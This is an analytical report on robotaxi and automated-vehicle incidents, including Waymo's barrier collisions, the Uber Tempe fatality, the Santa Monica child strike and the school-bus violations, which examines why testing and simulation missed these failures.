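Waymo attributed the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or responded to them, but did not say which explanation applied to which crash or give a more specific cause. The following explanation is therefore inferred from how sensors and simulators generally work, and its numbers are illustrative.

A lidar sensor scans its surroundings in rows of laser beams. If the rows are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them is about 7 centimetres at 20 metres. A level chain 2 centimetres thick will usually fall between two rows and return nothing. If the chain sags by 30 centimetres, about four rows cross it, each in two short stretches, and the software receives a few scattered points. A beam that only clips a link returns a weak echo, while the rest of its light travels on to the ground behind. Bar or mesh gates have a similar effect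 because many beams pass through the openings and hit the road beyond.

The gaps between beams probably do not explain the collisions by themselves. At 2 metres, the rows would be only 7 millimetres apart, and two or three of them would cross even a level chain. A car at 5 mph can stop in about 1.5 metres under the same braking assumptions as before. Unless the chain was in a blind spot near the bumper, the car should have had some usable lidar data in time to stop. The software may have received a signal and discarded it as noise or as something harmless. It has to ignore many weak returns from rain, exhaust and leaves, and a filter that removes those can also remove returns from a chain.

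Thin chains are hard to detect with cameras because they cover only a few pixels and can blend into the asphalt, especially at night. The car in Tempe, however, hit a chain in daylight.

Maps may not help with barriers that people put up and take down. If a mapping car visits a parking lot during business hours, the map will show an open entrance. When the owner hangs a chain across the entrance in the evening, an automated vehicle's sensors must detect the chain even though the map shows a clear route. NHTSA considered this possibility when it asked about devices moved after mapping, but its question does not establish that outdated maps caused any of the crashes.

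A simulator can hide all of these difficulties. To save computing time, engineers may represent a complicated object by a simple solid shape, such as the smallest box that encloses it. For the sagging chain, the box would be 30 centimetres high and as wide as the entrance. At 20 metres, the simulated lidar would return about four unbroken rows of points from the box, whereas a real lidar would detect only a few fragments of the chain. The simulated car would stop in every run, giving the engineers the "false confidence" that Lambertenghi and colleagues describe. Some simulations simplify further by giving the planning software the exact position of every object. They test whether the car stops for a chain it has detected, but not whether it detects one.

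Simulating more car parks would not solve this problem if every simulated chain had the same unrealistic shape. Engineers could compare the simulated sensor data with recordings of real chains, or hang chains of different thicknesses across a closed track at different times of day. The cars in these reports were moving at walking pace or slightly faster, so such tests would be cheap and fairly safe. Waymo may have run them, but its recall filing does not mention any.

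### Collisions after the fix and the end of the investigation

Waymo wrote that the November 2024 release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting chains and gates, but such collisions still occurred. In April 2025, a car turning into a parking lot in Tempe hit a metal chain across the entrance at 2 mph, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-10631* (2025). Waymo's *Report 30270-10891* (2025) records another chain collision in Tempe in May, at 4 mph shortly after 3 a.m. In San Francisco, also in April, a car traveling at 5 mph hit a similarly thin obstacle, a cord tied to a plastic chair and draped across the road (Waymo's *Report 30270-10602*, 2025).

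A third chain collision occurred in Phoenix that April, but Waymo did not learn of the damage to the chain until 26 June, according to its *Report 30270-11297* (2025). Because the company can take two months to learn of a damaged chain, some light contacts may never be included in the count.

The available numbers are not enough to confirm or refute Waymo's claim of a large improvement. The 16 collisions in the recall filing occurred over about 24 months, or roughly two every three months. At least three chain collisions followed in the five months after the whole fleet had the fix, a similar pace. But the fleet had grown from NHTSA's estimate of 444 vehicles in May 2024 to at least the 1,212 in the recall, so the same monthly total would mean fewer collisions per vehicle. However, there may have been more than three collisions after the fix, and a proper comparison would also need to account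 for how often cars encountered a chain or gate before and after the update.

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 July 2025, after 14 months, six months longer than its target. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that the agency took no further action, citing the two recalls and its analysis of the available data. By then, the agency had identified 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Much of the increase from the original 22 probably came from NHTSA's June 2024 letter asking Waymo for every similar incident since July 2021.

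Asianet Newsable's *US regulator closes probe into Waymo vehicles* gives the same totals and describes both recalls as efforts to improve how the cars perceived and reacted to objects. Waymo's two filings describe only 17 collisions, one with a pole and 16 with barriers, so they do not account for at least 92 of the 109 crashes. The investigation also covered parked vehicles and disregard of traffic controls, which neither recall addressed.

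Slow collisions with fixed objects have continued since then. In February 2026, a Waymo car in Los Angeles pulled forward under a covered driveway at 2 mph, and its roof sensor hit an overhead clearance bar, according to Waymo's *Report 30270-14172* (2026). In June, another reversed into a pole in a Phoenix parking lot at 1 mph after stopping to let a passenger out (Waymo's *Report 30270-15670* (2026)). These collisions may not have involved the faults that Waymo had recalled cars to fix, but they show that tests have to cover obstacles above and behind the car as well as ahead of it.

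### The robotaxi that fell into a pit in Chongqing

On 6 August 2025, a robotaxi from Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, fell into a 3-metre-deep construction pit in Chongqing, China. Bystanders lowered a wooden ladder so that the passenger, who was unharmed, could climb out, according to The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing*. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* later confirmed that the car had fallen in and that nobody was injured.

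The hazard here was a missing road surface, which can be harder to detect than an object standing on the road. Suppose a lidar sensor is 2 metres above the ground and a 4-metre-long pit begins 10 metres ahead. The beams that would have hit the missing road pass over the near edge and strike the far wall, no more than 80 centimetres below road level. The data contain a 4-metre gap in the road and a strip of wall, with nothing rising above the surface. Software that looks mainly for raised objects could miss this. It also cannot treat every gap as a hole, because puddles and very dark asphalt can also leave gaps by returning too little light to measure. A simulator that models the road as one continuous surface would not present this problem.

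The car may also have failed to detect barricades around the pit. Witnesses told The Standard that workers had put up barricades and warning signs there, but it was unclear whether the car had hit a barrier before it fell. If the barricades blocked its path, the car failed to respond to ordinary raised objects, and the pit only made the consequences worse. If they left a gap, the car had to recognise either the hole itself or the meaning of the signs. These two failures would require different tests, and the published accounts do not show which one occurred.

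Baidu responded that safety was its "top priority" and that its fleet had driven more than 100 million kilometres without an accident for which it was liable. That record does not show how often its cars had encountered an open pit, or whether the company had tested how they respond to one. Baidu staff in the district can also take over a car's steering and brakes remotely, but they could have prevented the fall only if one of them or the car had recognised the danger before the car reached the edge.

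## Collisions involving animals, debris, unusual vehicles and unexpected pedestrians

A pole or a chain stays in place, so a car only has to detect it and treat it as solid. For a person, an animal or another vehicle, the software must also predict its movement. That prediction often depends on how the software classifies the object, so a wrong label can lead to a collision with something that was in view for several seconds.

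### The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. An ADS under development was driving the car, a modified Volvo, while an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. Street lamps lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. The car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

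The sequence below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
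| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. With no record of movement, it usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a few positions to accumulate, the software combined them with the lane goal and predicted that she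 would travel along the road, although she was walking across it.

Labeling the woman a pedestrian would have helped only partly, because Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only if it had labeled her a pedestrian continuously.

A correct prediction could have prevented the crash even if it had come quite late. When the software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. By the time the software predicted that she would be in front of the car, only about 22 metres remained.

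Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second at this point, while it checked whether the danger was real and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber added this pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the software could apply maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Maximum braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

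Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then recreated the crash on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

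Uber already knew that people crossed the road like this. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times. Operators told NTSB that they occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. Uber relied on the operator to handle these crossings, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Of the five explanations, misjudged frequency comes closest, but Uber more seriously misjudged how reliably one person would watch the road.

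After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the pause. It then simulated the crash with the new version, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers wrote that version knowing how the crash had unfolded, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other crossings. But it shows that Uber could simulate the situation once it had a reason to.

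### Two collisions with the same towed pickup truck

Waymo's software made a different prediction error in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the traffic lane on the right, where a Waymo car approached from behind and hit it with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, both collisions happened at low relative speeds, and nobody was hurt.

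According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) for recall 24E-013, the pickup was towed facing backwards, so its front wheels were at the rear. These wheels were turned to one side and kept steering the pickup out of line with the tow truck.

According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the software had detected the pickup but "incorrectly predicted" its motion because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo did not explain the error further, and the recall filing again lists the cause as "NR". The word "persistent" suggests that the software may have predicted that the pickup would straighten out, as an ordinary trailer does after swinging out of line in a bend.

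Alternatively, the software may have predicted that the pickup would move in line with its body. Suppose that both trucks were travelling at 25 mph and the pickup was at 15 degrees to the road. A vehicle moving along that line would shift sideways at 2.9 metres per second and could move most of a lane's width in about a second. Software that predicted this would steer the car into space that the pickup still occupied. In either case, the pickup's recorded positions should have corrected the prediction within a few seconds. In Tempe, the software had discarded position data of this kind. Waymo has not disclosed how much weight its software gave to such data.

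Waymo called such a combination of vehicles "exceptionally rare", and its cars had driven more than 10 million miles by the time of the recall. But all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the next probably will too. Both cars met the same tow truck, so the second collision adds little evidence about how often the situation arises, but it does make it unlikely that the first was a chance failure.

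The scenario was probably missing from Waymo's tests, and a simulator might not have produced it by chance. Simulated vehicles usually follow ordinary steering rules, so they travel roughly in the direction they point. If every vehicle in a simulator does this, no number of runs will produce one that keeps moving at an angle to the direction it points. Engineers would have to break the rule deliberately, for example by rotating the vehicle ahead without changing its path.

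Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January 2024. It filed the recall of 444 vehicles in February, after all of them had received the fix. It was the company's first recall, according to The Independent's *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall*.

### Animals, debris and the decision to brake hard

In late October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco's Mission District killed KitKat, a liquor store's cat that was well known in the neighbourhood. Waymo told Mission Local (2025) that the car had stopped for passengers and that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". A complaint to the city placed the cat on the pavement when the car pulled in, according to The Star's *San Francisco mourns cat killed by Waymo self-driving car* (2025). That fits Waymo's account, but a video shows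 the cat under the car for several seconds before the car moved off, while a woman crouched beside it and tried to lure the cat out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

If the video is reliable, either the sensors could not detect the cat beneath the car, or the software did not treat it as a reason to wait. The Cruise robotaxi had failed in a similar way with a person underneath. The woman crouching next to the stationary car was also a good reason not to drive off, whatever was under it.

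Another Waymo car hit an unleashed dog in the city within weeks. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) mentioned "a few recent deadly incidents involving pets" but gave no total. In one documented collision with debris, a Waymo car hit a cord tied to a plastic chair in April 2025. Before the Tempe crash, an Uber test car had struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane. Crash reports alone can't show what share of encounters with animals or debris end in a collision, because nobody publishes how often the cars avoid them.

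Braking as hard as possible is not always the right response to a small object, because a car behind may not stop in time. In the earlier van scenario, the car stopped 4 metres short when the gap was 20 metres. Suppose a second car is following 10 metres behind it. If the second car's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 20 mph. If the first car brakes half as hard, the driver behind can stop in time, but the first car hits whatever is in front of it at about 14 mph.

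Gentle braking is better if the object is a plastic bag, and hard braking is better if it is a child. The planning software may have to choose before it is certain which one it is. In a simple version of the calculation, it should brake hard if

*p* × *H*(object) > *q* × *H*(rear)

where *p* is the probability that the object is a child, *H*(object) is the harm of hitting one, *q* is the probability that hard braking causes a rear-end collision, and *H*(rear) is the harm of that collision. If *q* is 10% and hitting a child counts as 100 times worse than a rear-end collision, the car should brake hard once the probability of a child exceeds 0.1%. For an animal whose death counts the same as a rear-end collision, the threshold is 10%. These weights are value judgements, and Waymo does not publish its own.

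Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded with its test cars in autonomous mode before the Tempe crash, 25 involved another vehicle hitting the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed needless braking by the test car.

Tests of this decision need traffic behind the car. On an empty road, *q* is zero, so a car that brakes hard for everything would pass as easily as one that balances the risks well. Concern about rear-end collisions cannot explain KitKat's death, because the car was already stationary and could have waited with almost no downside.

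### The child struck in Santa Monica in 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the tall SUV ahead. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The car stopped in its lane almost at once, and a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services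 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) notes that the company contacted NHTSA the same day. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that the impact speed was under 6 mph and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The company called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system. NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed.

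Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened investigation PE26001, which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to the opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency planned to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. NHTSA also planned to examine how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with a child.

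NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and that several other vehicles were double-parked nearby, but NTSB later reported that the SUV was waiting in a queue at a stop sign. Either arrangement would hide a child from an approaching car, but a test that reproduced only double-parked vehicles might not show how the software responds to a queue.

NHTSA then asked Waymo how often each car had passed through a school zone, how the company maps such zones and works out their speed limits, and how the cars detect children and groups of children. It also requested every relevant test and simulation, with the criteria used to judge safety. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but leaves every answer blank.

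Neither agency has announced a conclusion. NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published its account in March 2026. In November 2026, more than a month after NHTSA's eight-month target had passed, the Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's investigation but reported no outcome.

### Whether the approach speed should count

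Waymo's comparison appears to give the modelled human the same approach speed as the robotaxi, so it measures only how each reacts once the girl comes into view. If both brake at 6 metres per second squared, the robotaxi needs 4.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the modelled human needs 1.5 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.7-metre difference in 0.35 seconds, so braking about a third of a second earlier could account for the whole advantage that Waymo reports.

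A modest change in approach speed would have made a similar difference. If the robotaxi took half a second to react, then the girl came into view about 8 metres ahead and the modelled human took 0.85 seconds to react. The table shows what would have happened at other approach speeds if she had appeared at the same distance.

| Approach speed | Driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds | Driver who reacts in 0.85 seconds |
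|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.9 metres short | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops 2.3 metres short | Stops 0.3 metres short |
| 10 mph | Stops 4.1 metres short | Stops 2.5 metres short |

On these assumptions, the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had been travelling 2 mph slower, and a human with slower reactions would have avoided her at 13 mph. The reaction times are guesses, but other plausible values give similar results, because the robotaxi needed only about another 60 centimetres to stop when it hit her.

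Koopman argues that the car should be judged by this kind of caution. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues more broadly that calling a crash unavoidable ignores how a good driver responds to the risks of a setting before anything goes wrong. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts his standard with a hypothetical driver who is always attentive and never tired. Such a driver reacts well but would not necessarily slow down outside a school.

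In Waymo's defence, the car was well below the 25 mph limit at the point of impact, and many human drivers would have gone faster. The 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been speeding moments before the crash, which is possible but not established. The car had turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. If it began braking about 4 metres before the impact, it could have left the zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating gently at 0.8 metres per second squared.

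Quartz reported that Waymo's cars overall had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers on comparable roads, over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026. But this figure is an average over all streets and hours, so it can't be used to tell whether the cars slow down enough outside schools at drop-off time.

An assessment of the collision should include the approach speed, because the robotaxi's software chose it. The comparison with a modelled human is still useful for judging reaction, but it leaves out the choice of speed, and a slower approach could have made a quick reaction unnecessary. How much slower the car should have gone depends on what its sensors could detect as it turned the corner. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including footage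 of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

A child running out from between stopped vehicles is a standard test for automatic braking, so Waymo had very probably simulated something similar. If testing fell short here, it more likely used the wrong pass criterion than left out the scenario. Waymo presents the crash as evidence that its system works, which suggests that it judges such a run by how well the car responds once the child appears. If the criterion also required the car to slow down beside a queue of vehicles outside a school, the robotaxi could have failed it before the girl stepped into the road.

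## Robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses

In Santa Monica, a queue of vehicles hid a child until she stepped into the road. A stopped school bus can hide children too, so traffic law requires drivers to wait whether or not they can see anyone. All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm, the sign that swings out from the driver's side, extended, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this rule in Atlanta, Georgia, and Austin, Texas, though none hit anyone. Many stopped or slowed for the bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out.

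### The incidents in Atlanta and Austin

NHTSA opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October 2025 because of news footage from Atlanta. The agency's account, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), dates the incident to 22 September. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

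Atlanta's school district reported six such cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025). In videos the newspaper obtained, the cars crossed a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus. In the other cases, they slowed or stopped briefly before continuing. Police mailed Waymo six notices, each with a $1,000 fine.

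The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) recorded more. All its buses have had stop-arm cameras since 2016, according to KXAN's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported that these cameras caught 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. In one of them, on South First Street in November, the car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then accelerated past the bus before the student was out of the road.

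The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo about that case on 20 November. They put the rate at 1.5 violations a week in their letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

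The lawyers also complained that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo only began installing it that day and took until 17 November to reach every car. Some of the five cars may still have been running the old software, in which case Waymo's assurance was premature.

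### How a change in prediction made the cars drive on

Waymo explained the fault in its filing for recall 25E084, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The failure had four steps:

1. The car slowed or stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car was yielding, the software predicted what the bus and other road users intended to do.
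3. From these predictions, it calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or of another "priority vehicle", a category that includes public buses and school buses.
4. A feature that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles then made the car drive on, although the bus was still signalling.

The feature was not new, but Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. The filing does not describe the change further, but an example with invented numbers shows how it could have had this effect. Suppose the feature moves the car when the software estimates a more than 50% chance that the car is blocking a bus. If the old software estimated that chance at 30% for a bus letting children off, and the new software estimated it at 60%, the car would have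 stayed where it was before the release and driven on after it, although nobody had changed the feature or the rule about school buses.

This is a regression, because cars that had waited for school buses stopped doing so after an update to another part of the software. According to the filing, the corrected software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. The software must therefore have allowed this mistaken ranking before the update, but it did little harm until the new predictions triggered it. As in the Cruise crash, engineers who checked each part separately could have missed the danger of combining them.

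The regression does not explain every violation. Waymo's engineers found it while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some had passed them before. Atlanta's count goes back to May, three months before the release. The two districts had recorded 25 violations by mid-November, but Waymo links only 12 citations to this defect.

Waymo left the cause field in its filing blank and did not describe its tests. Since it had designed its cars to stop for school buses, it had very probably simulated such stops. But a simulation that ends once the car has stopped would give the same result with the old and new software. To catch this regression, the simulation would have to continue until the bus pulled in its stop arm, and the pass criterion would have to require the car to remain stopped, as Texas law does. That could mean a long run, since one bus in Austin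 had been signalling for nearly a minute when a Waymo car passed it, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

Tests of the new prediction software on its own might not have revealed the problem. If engineers compared its average accuracy with the old version's, better predictions for thousands of ordinary cars could have hidden worse ones for a few stopped buses. The school calendar may also have contributed, because Waymo's release is dated one day after Austin's schools reopened, and any road tests of it there in the preceding weeks would have included few encounters with school buses.

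### From the first known event to the recall

The dates below come from Waymo's filing, apart from those of NHTSA's actions.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 25 September | First of the 12 citations |
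| October | Engineers identify the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the next regular release |
| 5 November | Installation begins |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

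Waymo found the 22 September event through its own monitoring and received no citation for it. The incident in the Atlanta footage happened on the same date, but the two may be separate events. Waymo did not give a location, and in one description the car slowed to 5 mph, while in the other it stopped.

Waymo took about six weeks from the wide deployment to decide on a fix, and another two and a half to install it everywhere. A recall was not yet certain then. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it. Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one eight days later, after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

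### How rare the failure was

NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within 51 days. At that rate, the fleet would have driven about 14.6 million miles in that time, or about 1.2 million miles per citation.

The true rate of violations was almost certainly higher. A car that passes a bus is cited only if a camera or police officer records it, and the 22 September event shows that some cars were not cited. The number of recorded cases in a city depends partly on how closely its buses are monitored. Austin has cameras on every bus and reported the most violations, while the Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented cases. The cars may have committed fewer violations in Los Angeles, or fewer people may have been checking.

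The cars also had no chance to break the rule during most of the 14.6 million miles, because they were driving at night, at weekends or on roads without school buses. Austin ISD wanted the cars off the road for about 41 hours a week, a quarter of the week. If the fleet's miles were spread evenly over the week, it drove about 3.5 million miles in those hours and received about one citation per 300,000 miles. The most useful measure would be violations per stopped bus encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, every relevant test and simulation, and the criteria used to judge safety.

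Ordinary test driving could easily have missed a failure this rare. At a rate of one failure per 1.2 million miles, there was a 66% chance that 500,000 miles of testing with the new release would have found nothing. A 95% chance of finding at least one case would require about 3.6 million miles, which would take 100 cars 60 days of driving around the clock at 25 mph. Waymo's whole fleet covers that distance in less than two weeks, so the failure was likely to appear soon after release.

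Targeted tests could have been much more efficient, because a failure that is rare per mile may be common per school bus encounter. If the new software drove on in one of every 100 encounters, 300 varied and realistic simulated encounters would have a 95% chance of exposing the failure. Engineers could have found it without foreseeing the conflict with the priority-vehicle feature, by rerunning a large set of school bus scenarios to the end whenever any part of the software changed.

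### Violations after the fix

Austin's cameras kept recording violations after every car had the new software. The district counted its 20th on 1 December. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) reports another on 19 December, by which time KXAN had counted at least 22, with children visible in seven of the videos. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the district's total at 24 by mid-January. Five violations in about eight weeks is 0.6 a week, less than half the earlier rate, although schools were closed for part of that time.

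The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not enforce them, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a violation on 12 January that was not caused by the defect that prompted the recall.

An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction on an undivided road in Austin. The bus had its stop arms out and red lights flashing, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer.

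In this case the car had waited until a human agent gave it the wrong information. Simulations of the driving software alone would not reveal this problem, because they leave out the agent. A test would have to include wrong answers from the agent and check whether the car stays stopped when its own cameras show an extended stop arm. It would also have to cover what the agent can see, since a small or delayed image might not show the bus's lights clearly.

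The prompt suggests that the software was unsure about the signals. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with Austin ISD to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which also suggests that the software had difficulty recognising them. One possible reason is that a strobe light is lit for only a small part of each cycle, so many camera frames show it dark. If a simulator showed the lights as constantly lit, or gave the planning software the bus's status directly, the cars could pass every test and still misread a real bus. Inaccurate simulation would then explain some of the later violations, but Waymo has not confirmed this.

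NTSB's investigation also covers a violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and NTSB later added one from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, wrote that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem and that he expected NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Violations did continue after the recall, but the update may have fixed the fault the recall described while other causes remained, as the January case suggests.

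On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which will also examine what caused the later incidents. As with the chains and gates, the problem had continued after a recall. The agency wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but it kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If that total includes the 25 violations recorded in Atlanta and Austin by mid-November, at least 26 more must have followed, far more than the news reports describe. The period after the update was much longer than the roughly two months when the defective release was in wide use, so the higher count would not show that the update made matters worse.

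Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", The Straits Times reported. Bot Mutiny could not verify this. If true, it is good evidence of improvement in Austin, where every bus has cameras. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November, so at 0.6 violations a week the district would have recorded about 12. Recording none would be very unlikely by chance, provided that the cameras still worked and the cars still drove the same streets at school hours. The reply is weaker evidence of improvement in cities where few buses have cameras, and it does not cover violations that nobody cited.

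The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) gives 2,895 as the number of vehicles Waymo had updated by 17 November 2025, but Waymo's filing puts that number at 3,067. NHTSA was still using 3,067 when it opened the Santa Monica investigation in January 2026. Waymo may have retired some cars before the query or corrected its earlier count, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has publicly explained the difference.

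### Whether human drivers are a fair comparison

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November update had brought the cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). He repeated the claim when the NTSB opened its investigation, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported. Neither statement included a violation rate for Waymo's cars or for human drivers.

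Waymo cited its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) noted that independent analyses support the company's broader claim to be safer than human drivers. But none of the violations involved a collision, so they would not affect the injury crash rate however often they happened.

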